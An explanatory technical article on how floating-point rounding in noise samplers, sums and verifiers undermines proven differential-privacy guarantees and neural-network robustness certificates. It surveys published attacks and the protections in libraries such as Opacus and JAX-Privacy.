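# How floating-point errors have broken proven privacy and robustness guarantees

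## Proven guarantees and computer arithmetic

Proofs of guarantees about software usually treat every quantity as a real number with unlimited digits, but computers store a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. This rounding is mostly harmless, but it can make a proven guarantee false. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) examined programs that publish a count plus random noise, which should keep anyone from learning for certain whether the true count is 0 or 1. In ordinary computer arithmetic, one number just above 1.5 could appear only if the true count was 1, and the next number the computer can store could appear only if the true count was 0.

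The published failures of this kind come mainly from two fields, differential privacy and certified robustness. Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. Certified robustness means a proof that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. Researchers are still finding new cases. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) lists cases from Mironov's to a recent audit of Apple's privacy software.

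### How computers store and round numbers

A floating-point number is a number in base-two scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. It has the form m · 2^q, where m and q are integers, m has at most p binary digits and q lies within fixed limits. Single precision (32 bits) has p = 24, and double precision (64 bits) has p = 53.

The computer uses all p digits of m wherever it can, so the size of a number determines its exponent q. Neighbouring numbers with the same q differ by one unit of m, so the spacing between them is 2^q, and it doubles at every power of two. There are as many double-precision numbers between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1, although the second interval is twice as long. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, count about 131,000 of them in a tiny interval that starts at 10 and about 16,000 in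 an interval of the same length that starts at 100. Once numbers are large enough for the spacing to reach 2, odd whole numbers can no longer be represented.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Spacing just above 1 | First missing whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit, common in machine learning) | 8 | 0.0078 | 257 |
| Single precision | 24 | 0.00000012 | 16,777,217 |
| Double precision | 53 | 0.00000000000000022 | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

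The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls between two other floating-point numbers. The IEEE 754 standard, which most processors follow, requires the computer to return the exact result rounded once. The survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) describes the default rounding rule, which picks the nearest floating-point number or, in a tie, the one whose significand m is even. The error of one operation is then at most half the spacing between neighboring numbers, or about one part in 17 million in single precision. The standard requires this rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. It only recommends it for functions such as the logarithm, and common mathematical libraries differ in the last digits of their results.

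*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, to show how rounding can change a result. In single precision, the spacing between representable numbers just above 2^24 is 2, so 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. The tie rounds to 2^24, whose significand is even, and the subtraction leaves 0. In double precision, the spacing at that size is 2^−28, so the computer stores 2^24 + 1 exactly and the answer is 1.

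The order of operations can change the result of a floating-point sum, although it makes no difference with real numbers. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the numbers just above 2^53 are spaced 2 apart and 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Subtracting first, as in 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, gives 1.

Each step here was accurate by ordinary standards. The addition was off by one part in 2^53, and the subtraction was exact. But the result is 0 instead of 1, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels the digits they share, leaving the addition's error as large as the correct answer.

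Rounding can also break a property that a function has for all real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which some neural networks apply to the numbers passing through them. In exact arithmetic SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.0000029. The second denominator, whose exact value is about 16.0000029, is halfway between two single-precision numbers and is rounded up, which makes the result slightly too small. A valid proof about the formula would therefore not apply to the code if it relied on SoftSign never decreasing.

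### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of programs that answer questions about a dataset with some randomness in the answer. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A randomised program A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that one person's data hardly changes the probability of anything the program might publish. Equivalently, seeing the output can shift an observer's odds between D and D′ by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever else the observer knows. With ε = 1/3 that factor is about 1.4, so an observer who began at even odds can end up at most about 58% sure of either dataset.

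The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to achieve this for a numerical answer f(D). It publishes f(D) plus noise from the Laplace distribution with scale λ = Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that f can change between neighbours. For a count of people, Δ is 1. The density of the noise at z is exp(−|z|/λ) / (2λ), which has a sharp peak at zero and symmetrical tails.

The proof compares the noise values that produce the output y, which are y − f(D) on one dataset and y − f(D′) on the other. These values differ by at most Δ, so their densities differ by a factor of at most exp(Δ/λ), which is e^ε. The proof assumes that the noise can take both values, which is always true over the real numbers. But a noise sampler on a computer produces only certain floating-point numbers, and one of the two values may not be among them.

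Pure differential privacy fails if some output has positive probability on D and probability zero on D′. The inequality then requires a positive number to be at most e^ε times zero, which is false however large ε is. An observer who sees that output can rule out D′.

Adding a large amount of noise does not by itself protect privacy. Mironov gives the example of a program that adds only even numbers to a count. Even if the noise runs into the thousands and makes the answer useless, the published number is odd whenever the true count is odd, and even whenever it is even. If two neighbouring datasets have counts that differ by 1, an observer can therefore tell which one is real.

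Many systems use a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Outputs possible on only one of the two datasets are then tolerable only if their total probability is at most δ, which gives a proof some room to account for rounding. *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Cut Release* (2026), which concerns statistics about graphs, notes that a sampler with finitely many bits cannot reproduce a continuous distribution. It then bounds the difference between the actual and ideal probabilities of any set of outputs by a number ν. An ideal guarantee of (ε, δ₀) becomes (ε, δ₀ + (1 + e^ε)ν) for the program. The added term combines ν from the left-hand side of the inequality with e^ε ν from the right.

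This calculation therefore turns a pure guarantee into an approximate one. Proving the approximate guarantee requires the calculation, but most privacy proofs omit it. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that several widely used libraries have added protections against floating-point problems, and says these help but do not remove the mismatch between continuous mechanisms and finite arithmetic.

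This matters in practice because large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use differential privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to assess. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes "privacy hazards" that arise when people implement the mathematics in working systems.

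### Robustness certificates and verifiers

A classifier network computes a score for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest score. Small, deliberate changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make it output the wrong class. A robustness certificate is a claim that every input within distance r of a given input x₀ gets the same class as x₀. The distance r is the certified radius.

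For each rival class, the margin is the correct class's score minus the rival's score. The certificate is true if the smallest margin over all inputs within r is above zero for every rival. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such claims, as well as other properties, and usually returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-standing test case in which the network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property is that the network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

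A verifier is sound if every claim it verifies is true, and complete if it verifies every true claim. Complete verifiers can become impractically slow as networks grow, because finding the exact minimum margin is an NP-complete problem for the most common kind of network. Many verifiers therefore compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum margin instead. If this bound is above zero, so is the margin. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown".

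A sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify some true claims, but users can trust the certificates it issues. If the verifier is unsound, they can't trust any of its certificates, because they can't tell the false ones from the true. The verifier proves a claim by showing that a lower bound is greater than zero, so a rounding error that changes the bound from −0.000001 to 0.000001 can make it certify a claim it hasn't proved.

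### Statistical and deterministic guarantees

A sound verifier proves deterministically that a property holds for every input in a region. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority answer, and derives a certified radius from the size of the majority. Because the copies are a random sample, the radius can by chance be too large, and the user sets the acceptable probability of this error. For this reason, Li, Xie and Li (2020) class smoothing as probabilistic verification in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness, and give 99.9% as a typical confidence level.

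Differential privacy is also statistical, but its claim is itself about probabilities. The theorem holds with certainty for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs.

An error in the sixteenth digit can break a statistical guarantee, because the guarantee's allowances don't cover faulty arithmetic. The 0.1% in a smoothing certificate covers the chance of an unlucky sample, and the ε in a privacy guarantee accounts for the overlap between two ideal noise distributions. Like a verifier's proof, both guarantees depend on inequalities derived for exact real numbers, and both make a claim about every case, so even a rare exception violates them. The two fields also share some mathematics. Li and colleagues list a family of smoothing certificates inspired by differential privacy.

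### What a certified claim is about

A certified claim may concern any of three objects. The first is the real-number function in the proof, whose weights and sums are exact. The second is the program that computes the certificate, which usually works in floating-point arithmetic. The third is the deployed program, which runs on particular hardware with its own libraries, number format, batch size and order of operations.

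For a neural network, Manino and colleagues write f for the function on real numbers and use a separate symbol for the "digital artefact" that a computer executes. The verifier is another program. Its own rounding can make its result incorrect for f, for instance when it reports a positive lower bound but the true minimum is negative. Its result can also be correct for f while the deployed network behaves differently, which is why Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would fix only the first kind of error.

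In privacy software, the proof covers the ideal mechanism, while other code calculates the sensitivity and noise scale, and a sampler generates the noise when a query arrives. Different teams may produce these parts. *DPSQL+* (2026), a library for private database queries, checks the structure of each query so that it can analyse sensitivity. It uses another library, OpenDP, to generate the noise and compute the low-level sums, because ordinary floating-point code is vulnerable to attack.

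People move between the three objects without noticing. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, most publications on neural network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the verified model extends to the original implementation. Verifiers commonly read a network from a file in the ONNX exchange format, which lists the layers but not the order in which a machine will add the products inside them. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes neural networks in the proof language Lean, also warns that one can prove a property of one object while the deployed system executes another.

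A deployed program may also not perform the same arithmetic every time it runs. Parallel hardware splits a long sum into pieces and may combine them in a different order on each run. Software chooses among several algorithms for the same operation depending on the workload, and may fuse neighbouring layers to save time. Each of these choices can change the last digits of a result, which sometimes changes the answer completely. In double precision, for example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 or 1 depending on the order of operations. Boldo and colleagues add that the specialised cores in machine-learning chips often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, which makes it very hard to prove anything about code that runs on them.

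### Why nothing looks wrong

Some numerical errors are obvious. Manino and colleagues recall that a faulty conversion between number types once destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight. But when a numerical error invalidates a certified claim, the program finishes without raising an error and prints a plausible number or the word "verified".

In Mironov's example, the noise has a scale of 3 and the telltale difference between two outputs is 2^−52, about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller. A plot of a million samples would look like a correct Laplace curve. Mironov describes the effects as "observable in vanishingly small scales" and almost unrelated to numerical accuracy, so the usual check that answers are accurate enough does not detect them. Processors can set a flag when a result is inexact, but Boldo and colleagues call checking such flags without a serious loss of speed almost hopeless,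 and rounding is so routine that the flag would be set nearly all the time.

A false robustness certificate is just as hard to notice. The network still classifies ordinary inputs correctly, and random testing is unlikely to find the inputs that violate the guarantee because there may be only a handful among billions. But an adversary who understands floating-point arithmetic can search for them.

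## Checking the random noise behind a privacy guarantee

To check a noise sampler, an assessor compares the program's possible outputs on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′. A floating-point program has finitely many possible outputs, so the assessor can check the inequality that defines ε-differential privacy for one output at a time. If the inequality holds for each output, it holds for any set of outputs.

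An output that is possible on D but impossible on D′ breaks the guarantee, and outputs that are possible on both can break it too. Suppose three of the sampler's equally likely internal random numbers lead to an output y on D, and only one does on D′. Then y is three times as likely on D, while a guarantee with ε = 1/3 allows a factor of only 1.4. For the (ε, δ) version, the assessor sums Pr[A(D) = y] − e^ε · Pr[A(D′) = y] over all outputs y for which it is positive. The total must not exceed δ.

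Ordinary quality checks on random-number code do not test any of this, because they look at the noise by itself, without a second dataset.

### How a logarithm leaves gaps

The textbook way to generate Laplace noise is to draw a uniform random number U between 0 and 1, compute −λ ln(U) and attach a random sign. With real numbers, this gives exactly the Laplace distribution. The value −λ ln(U) is greater than t when U is less than e^(−t/λ), which happens with probability e^(−t/λ). This is the tail probability of the exponential distribution that forms each half of the Laplace curve.

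The first problem is generating U. Floating-point numbers are denser near zero, so "uniform between 0 and 1" has no agreed meaning for them, and Mironov found that programming languages implement it differently. Python's generator returns multiples of 2^−53, while C#'s returns multiples of 1/(2^31 − 1), which leaves about two billion possible values. Each value of U gives one size of noise, so if U has few possible values, most floating-point numbers can never occur as noise.

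The logarithm would leave gaps even if U could take every floating-point value. Mironov applied a standard logarithm function to runs of consecutive double-precision numbers. Just above 2/π, or about 0.637, the inputs are 2^−53 apart and the logarithm has a slope of about 1.57, so the exact results are about 3.14 · 2^−54 apart. Floating-point numbers near those results, around −0.45, are only 2^−54 apart, so roughly two out of three of them are never produced. Just above 1/π, the exact results are closer together than the floating-point numbers around them, so some neighbouring inputs round to the same output. Multiplying by λ adds another rounding step. With λ = 3, some noise values came up several times and others never.

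These gaps harm privacy because the true answer shifts the noise, so the two datasets have different gaps in their outputs. To publish a number near 1.5, the program needs noise near 1.5 if the true answer is 0, and noise near 0.5 if the true answer is 1. Those two noise values come from different parts of the logarithm, with different spacings and gaps. As a result, in Mironov's example, the output 1.5 + 2 · 2^−52 (1.5000000000000004) requires a true answer of 1, while 1.5 + 3 · 2^−52 (1.5000000000000007) requires a true answer of 0.

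Such outputs are common. Mironov measured how often an answer from one dataset was impossible on the other, for true answers 0 and 1 and values of λ from 0.01 to 3. The rate was close to 100% for the smallest λ and never fell below 35%. It was higher when U was limited to multiples of 2^−53 than when U could take every double-precision value. The results held, with some variation, across five programming languages, three operating systems and two processor types. These rates are conservative because Mironov counted only impossible outputs, not those that were merely much more likely on one dataset.

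An assessor must check the sum of the true answer and the noise, because the privacy guarantee can fail even when the noise has no gaps. Suppose Laplace noise with λ = 1 could take every double-precision value, and the true answer is 0 on one dataset and 1 on another. On the first dataset, about 20% of outputs fall between 0 and 1/2. At least half of those are not multiples of 2^−53, because double-precision values below 1/2 are spaced more finely than that. On the second dataset, an output in the same range requires noise between −1 and −1/2. Noise of that size is always a multiple of 2^−53, so the sum is too. About one in ten outputs from the first dataset would therefore be impossible on the second.

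### Why more noise did not help

Adding more noise may not stop a leak. Mironov tried λ = 10^6 with true counts of 100 and 101. Noise at that scale is usually far larger than either count, and the corresponding ε is 10^−6, which should limit the change in an observer's odds to a factor of about 1.000001. A single answer still ruled out one of the two databases almost 40% of the time.

A short calculation explains why. Take a positive output a that is much larger than the true counts, and let 2^k be the next power of two above it. Floating-point numbers near a are 2^(k−53) apart. The values of U that lead there lie close to e^(−a/λ), and as long as 2^k is below about 0.69λ, they are between 1/2 and 1, where the spacing is 2^−53. Comparing the number of available inputs with the number of floating-point numbers they would have to cover gives the fraction that the program can reach:

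(2^k / λ) · e^(−a/λ).

For λ = 10^6 and an output near 200,000, 2^k is 262,144 and the fraction is about 0.21. Mironov assumes, as a heuristic, that the gaps on the two datasets fall independently. If they do, nearly four fifths of the outputs in that area rule out the neighbouring dataset. The calculation covers outputs up to about 0.69λ in either direction and accounts for almost 90% of the violations the experiment found.

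The fraction depends only on how a and 2^k compare with λ. Doubling the noise doubles both the typical output and the spacing around it, so the proportion of gaps stays the same. More noise therefore makes the answer less accurate without making it harder to exclude a dataset.

This defeats the usual way of limiting access to a database, which is to add up the ε of each query and stop answering once the total reaches a fixed privacy budget. An analyst who asks for very noisy answers uses almost none of the budget per query, yet each answer still has about a 40% chance of ruling out the wrong dataset. Ten such answers use a total ε of 10^−5, and if the chances are independent, all ten fail to rule it out only about 0.6% of the time.

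All four general-purpose systems available in 2012 used some version of the textbook sampler, though they otherwise had little in common. PINQ was a query language, and Fuzz was a programming language that tracked sensitivity automatically. Airavat ran untrusted code on large datasets under strict access controls, while GUPT ran an analyst's program on many samples of the data and averaged the results. Airavat's public code had a placeholder where the noise routine should be, so Mironov used the library from Airavat's own performance tests. Several of these systems had carefully blocked other leaks, such as those through running time, but data could still leak through the noisy answers, which were supposed to be safe to release.

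Mironov's attack on PINQ recovered the entire contents of a database of 18,000 records, using fewer than 1,000 queries and a total privacy budget below 10^−6. Mironov assumed that the analyst could choose each query based on earlier answers and see every digit of the result. An agency that publishes a fixed table of rounded figures reveals much less to an observer. But PINQ was meant to let people freely query data they weren't trusted with, and its guarantee was worthless for that use. Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, adds the noise and then rounds the answer coarsely.

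### Choosing from a public list

A program can leak private data through rounding even if it never publishes a computed number. The exponential mechanism picks one item from a public list, favouring items that score well on the private data. Ilvento (2019), in *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a company that sets a price from a confidential survey. If no customer will pay more than $10, adding noise to the best price could push it to $10.01, where nothing sells. The mechanism instead scores every price on a list and is more likely to pick the profitable ones.

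In the calculation, each item o gets a penalty u(o) from the data and a weight e^(−ε·u(o)). The program picks each item with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If one person can change any penalty by at most 1, the choice is 2ε-differentially private. The result is an entry on a public list, so it has no telltale last digits.

Rounding during the calculation can break the guarantee. Double precision cannot represent positive numbers below about 10^−324, so the weight of a heavily penalised item can round to zero, and then the program never picks it. If one person's record changes the penalty enough to make the weight round to zero, the program can pick the item on one dataset but not on its neighbour. Adding a very small weight to a very large running total also leaves the total unchanged, just as 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, so the item has no chance of being picked.

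Ilvento showed that either effect could reveal, with high probability, whether a particular person was in the data, and that the first could do so in a single run. The penalties here obeyed their sensitivity limit, so an auditor who checked only sensitivity would have approved them. Requiring every weight to be positive catches weights that round to zero but misses those too small to change the sum. Checking each addition is awkward because powers of e almost never have an exact binary value, so the sums are slightly off anyway.

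The repair uses 2 instead of e as the base of the weights. For a wide range of privacy parameters and penalties, the weights then have short, exact binary forms, and a high-precision library can add them without rounding. The only remaining approximation comes from converting the privacy parameter back to base e to report it.

### Gaussian noise

Private machine learning mostly uses Gaussian noise. Its tails are thinner than Laplace tails, so very large errors are rarer, and it gives tighter bounds on the total privacy loss from many noisy releases. Gaussian noise provides only the (ε, δ) version of the guarantee. For small ε, a common choice of standard deviation is Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, which is about 9.7 for a count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5.

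People had suspected for some years that Gaussian samplers shared the Laplace fault, but the published method for Laplace noise did not work on them. A Laplace sampler takes the logarithm of one random number. Gaussian samplers use different formulas, so Jin and colleagues had to analyse each kind separately. The Box–Muller method and the related polar method turn two random numbers into two Gaussian values, and most implementations return one and save the other for the next call. The Ziggurat method produces one value at a time, usually by multiplying a random whole number by an entry in a fixed table.

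All of these methods generate noise by applying fixed arithmetic to whole numbers from a limited range, so there are many floating-point numbers they can never produce. How much an observer learns from these gaps depends on the method. When a method uses two random numbers, different pairs can produce the same output, so the observer sometimes draws the wrong conclusion. The observer also needs the companion value, which a program usually reveals if it publishes several noisy numbers in a row, as in a histogram. Neither limitation applies to the Ziggurat method, which leaked more in the experiments.

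Jin and colleagues tested the polar sampler in NumPy (Python's main numerical library), the Box–Muller sampler in the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the Ziggurat sampler in the programming language Go, and found all three vulnerable. NumPy's newer random functions also use the Ziggurat method.

One test used a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records and asked how many people had credit above 16,000. The true answer was 0 or 1, depending on a single record. In a million trials at each setting, an observer of the Go sampler could reach a conclusion about the true answer in at least 76% of cases, and at least 99% of those conclusions were right. For NumPy and PyTorch, the observer could reach a conclusion in 1.7% to 92.8% of cases, depending on the setting, and at least 89% of the conclusions were right. Some success is expected at large values of ε, where the guarantee is weak,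 but at small values it violates the guarantee. With δ = 10^−5, the guarantee allows a total probability of at most one in 100,000 for outputs that are possible on only one of the datasets.

### The test on private training

Neural networks learn by computing a gradient, a list of one number per parameter that indicates how to adjust the network to reduce its error on a batch of examples. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, first scales down any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that the limit becomes the sensitivity of the sum. It then adds Gaussian noise to every number in the summed gradient and updates the network with the result. An accounting method computes the total ε and δ over all the batches.

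Jin and colleagues tested this with Opacus, Meta's library for private training in PyTorch, using the library's example network for recognising handwritten digits. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. The network had 26,010 parameters, each batch had 64 images, and ε ranged from 0.1 to 0.68. The observer saw the noisy gradient for one batch and had to decide which of two candidate batches, identical except for one image, had produced it.

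In the version that worked, every image in the first batch showed the same digit, from 1 to 9, and the second batch had a 0 in place of one of those images. The observer picked the right batch up to 92.56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The guarantee should have kept this below about 66% even at ε = 0.68, the weakest setting in the experiment. As with Laplace noise, the success rate rose as the noise grew. It was so high partly because a single batch yields 26,010 noisy numbers, any of which might fit only one candidate.

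The experiment models federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send noisy gradients to a central server. The observer was that server, and it also knew every record in both candidate batches and only had to say which batch was real. Someone who downloads a finished model has much less information, because they see only the combined effect of many noisy steps, not the individual gradients or the candidate batches. But the privacy proof for DP-SGD treats every noisy gradient as public and assumes that the adversary may know all records but one, so a certificate derived from it covers the observer in this experiment, where the guarantee failed.

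The test did not work when the batch contained a normal mixture of digits and the replacement was another ordinary image. The two gradients were then close together, and the noisy values fell in areas with similar proportions of gaps. With the odd digit out, the gradient was 1.34 times as long as in the mixed case, which was enough to move the noisy values into areas where the proportions differed. The test's failure on ordinary batches limits what the experiment shows about everyday risk, but it does little to restore the guarantee, which is supposed to hold for every pair of neighbouring batches, and particularly for a person whose data is unusual.

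Jin and colleagues told the maintainers of the affected privacy libraries about their results before publication, and the Opacus maintainers proposed a fix. They also found a separate fault in some samplers designed to avoid floating-point gaps, which leak information through their running time.

### What current training libraries do

Researchers knew about the gap between the proof and the code when these libraries were new. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) cites Mironov's result and leaves open the task of building a provable floating-point implementation of DP-SGD. Most private training still runs without such an implementation.

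By default, Opacus draws its noise with a single call to PyTorch's standard Gaussian sampler, the kind of sampler that failed in the MNIST test. According to the library's *Privacy Engine* reference page, users must turn on "secure mode" to switch to a cryptographically secure random number generator and prevent "certain floating-point arithmetic-based attacks".

In secure mode, Opacus discards one Gaussian value, then adds four new ones and halves the total. The sum of four independent Gaussian values has twice the standard deviation of one, so halving it gives noise of the intended size. Combining four draws is meant to hide the gaps in the values that any single draw can produce. According to a comment in the source code, untangling n pairs of draws would take about 2^(53(2n−1)) steps. One pair would take 2^53 steps, which the comment describes as easy to break, and the two pairs in use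 would take 2^159, far beyond any computer.

That argument is about how much work an attack would take, and it assumes that each draw really carries 53 random binary digits and that nobody finds a shortcut. It does not show that every output possible on one dataset is possible on its neighbour with similar probability. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* describes secure mode as "a heuristic" that provides no formal guarantee against floating-point faults, which seems fair. Secure mode probably still stops the published attack, and an assessor should prefer a model trained with it to one trained without it.

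An assessor also cannot tell from the reported ε which mode was on. Opacus's three accounting methods all calculate ε from the noise level, the sampling of batches and the number of steps, on the assumption that the noise is ideal, so ε is the same whichever noise sampler ran. The training configuration records which mode was on, but a model card that lists only ε and δ leaves it out.

Secure mode has also been hard to install. It depends on a separate package, torchcsprng. In the PyTorch forum thread *Dependencies for `csprng` becoming untenable?*, one user reported that the package still required PyTorch 1.8.1 when version 2.0 was already out. The same user said Opacus shows "a pretty loud warning" when the secure generator is off. Another user could not install the package on an Apple laptop or on Google's cloud notebooks. Users with these problems can train without the secure generator,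 despite the warning, or stay on old software.

Secure mode combines a cryptographic generator with a gap-free sampler, which solve different problems. The generator makes the random numbers unpredictable, so that an adversary can't predict the noise and subtract it. But putting unpredictable numbers through the same formula still leaves the same gaps. According to an answer in another forum thread, *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus*, the library also uses the secure generator to choose which examples go into each batch. If an insecure generator is used there, training is still differentially private, but the user can't claim the smaller ε that comes from picking batches at random.

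TensorFlow Privacy, an older Google library for training models, has no comparable option. A user pointed out on the project's issue page that its documentation describes no floating-point protection for the noise. Google's separate library for published statistics does have such protection. It generates Gaussian noise with a binomial sampler designed to resist leaks from floating-point arithmetic.

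Google's newer training library is JAX-Privacy. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) report in *JAX-Privacy* that the library has been used to fine-tune models with billions of parameters and to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, from scratch under differential privacy. They consider silent failure perhaps the most dangerous problem. A normal bug makes training go wrong, but a broken privacy mechanism often makes it go better, because the model learns more from the data than it should. A floating-point gap is even harder to notice, because the noise has the right size and accuracy does not change.

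JAX-Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.noise_addition* shows that the library generates noise with JAX's standard Gaussian function. By default, the noise has the same number format as the gradients. After adding it, the library converts the result back to the gradients' format. The module has no counterpart to Opacus' secure mode and no warning about missing outputs. This does not show that VaultGemma leaks anything, because the MNIST test needed the noisy gradients themselves, which people who download VaultGemma do not get. But VaultGemma's stated guarantee is a theorem about ideal Gaussian noise, and the library's sampler does not come with a proof that its noise is close enough to the ideal.

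Good randomness takes a lot of computation, which helps explain why developers accept this. VaultGemma's training used quadrillions of Gaussian draws and petabytes of random data, according to *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*. But in that paper's tests, secure mode was only slightly slower than the paper's own sampler, which added 3% to 7% to training time with batches of 512. Earlier measurements with batches of 32 put the overhead of cryptographically secure noise at 74% to more than 400%. The overhead is higher with small batches because the program generates noise more often for the same amount of training.

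Developers also have reason to use shorter number formats, because they are faster. In a benchmark in JAX-Privacy's *Mixed Precision Training*, a matrix multiplication took 541 milliseconds in double precision, 35 in single precision and under 6 in a 16-bit format. For efficiency and stable training, the guide recommends at least single precision for summing the gradients and adding the noise, and any format that works in non-private training for the rest. The advice is sensible, but following it does not close the gaps, because Mironov found them in double precision.

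PyTorch's *Introducing Mixed Precision Training in Opacus* explains how Opacus users can convert a whole model to the 16-bit format bfloat16 before private training begins. When the developers fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters this way, it processed 3.4 times as many examples per second as in single precision, with no loss of quality. Their experiments measure accuracy, memory and speed, but do not examine which noisy gradients can occur in the shorter format on one batch but not on a neighbouring one.

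## Checking how much one person can change a computed sum

A program that samples Laplace noise perfectly can still protect people poorly if it adds too little. The Laplace mechanism gives its noise the scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity claimed for the answer. If one person can change the computed answer by cΔ instead, the probabilities of an output on two neighbouring datasets can differ by a factor of up to exp(cΔ ÷ (Δ/ε)) = e^(cε), so the program provides only cε-differential privacy. A claimed ε of 0.5 is really 1 when c is 2, and 16 when c is 32. With an ε of 16, one answer can shift an observer's odds by a factor of almost nine million.

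When a program understates the sensitivity, every output can still be possible on both datasets, so a search for impossible outputs may miss the error. Extra noise does help here, but only if whoever sets the amount knows c, and the faulty programs calculate their noise as if c were 1.

The published cases concern sums, which also underlie averages, variances and the gradient step in private training. A library normally clips every value to a fixed range from L to U before adding. Let Δ be the most that one record can change the sum. If neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one record, Δ is the larger of |L| and |U|. If the number of records is public and neighbours differ in the value of one record, Δ is U − L. Both formulas are correct for exact addition.

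### Mironov's example

Mironov noticed in 2012 that computed sums could break such a bound. In his example, the first value in a list is 2^30, and the other 2^30 values (about a billion) are all −2^−23. The exact total is 2^30 − 128. Double-precision numbers just below 2^30 are 2^−23 apart, so a program that adds from left to right computes this total exactly.

When the first value is 1 larger, the running total starts just above 2^30, where the spacing between floating-point numbers is 2^−22. Each small value is half that spacing, so every subtraction produces a tie, and the tie rule rounds the running total back to where it was. The billion subtractions therefore have no effect, and the program returns 2^30 + 1. Changing the input by 1 has changed the computed sum by 129.

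In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022), Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues point out that this does not by itself show that a library understates sensitivity. Mironov assumed that a person could change one value by at most 1. Under the usual definition, a person's record can appear, disappear or take any value in the permitted range. Here the range would have to include 2^30 + 1, so a library would report a sensitivity of more than a billion, far above the change of 129.

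### Overflow, rounding and order

Casacuberta and colleagues then found cases that do break the usual bound and traced them to four causes: integer overflow, a single rounding, repeated rounding and reordering. The table gives a worked example of each, and the paragraphs after it explain the arithmetic.

| Cause | Number format | Permitted values | Claimed sensitivity | Change in the computed sum |
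|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 32-bit integers | 0 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,293,967,296 |
| Single rounding | Double precision | 1 to 1 + 2^−52 | 2^−52 | 32 · 2^−52 |
| Repeated rounding | Single precision | −1 to 4 | 4 | 1,000,004 |
| Reordering | Single precision | 1 to 2 | 2 | 16,777,216 |

Whole numbers can overflow because computers also store them in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2,147,483,647, and on many systems a larger result wraps around to the negative end of the range. Suppose a program adds up salaries clipped to one million, and 2,147 salaries at the limit bring the total to 2,147,000,000. Adding one more salary at the limit changes the total to −2,146,967,296, a jump of more than four billion. Noise calibrated to a sensitivity of one million can't hide that change.

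The single-rounding example has 33 records, each equal to either 1 or 1 + 2^−52, the next double-precision number. The number of records is public, so the claimed sensitivity is 2^−52. But the total is about 33, and double-precision numbers between 32 and 64 are 2^−47 apart. If 16 records have the higher value, the exact total lies halfway between 33 and the next double-precision number, and the computer rounds the tie down to 33. If a seventeenth record also has the higher value, the exact total is just past halfway and the computer rounds it up. Changing that one record therefore moves the result by 2^−47, which is 32 times the claimed sensitivity.

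More accurate addition does not fix this. Kahan summation, which Mironov suggested for his own example, tracks the amount lost in each addition and feeds it into the next. Pairwise summation adds the values in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, so that each value passes through fewer additions. Both reduce the accumulated error, but as Casacuberta and colleagues explain, neither removes the single-rounding problem. The final answer must still be a floating-point number. If the 33 records are changed one at a time from the lower value to the higher value, the closest double-precision answer starts at 33 and ends at 33 + 2^−47, with no double-precision number in between. Changing one of those records must therefore cause the whole jump, even if the program adds perfectly and rounds only once.

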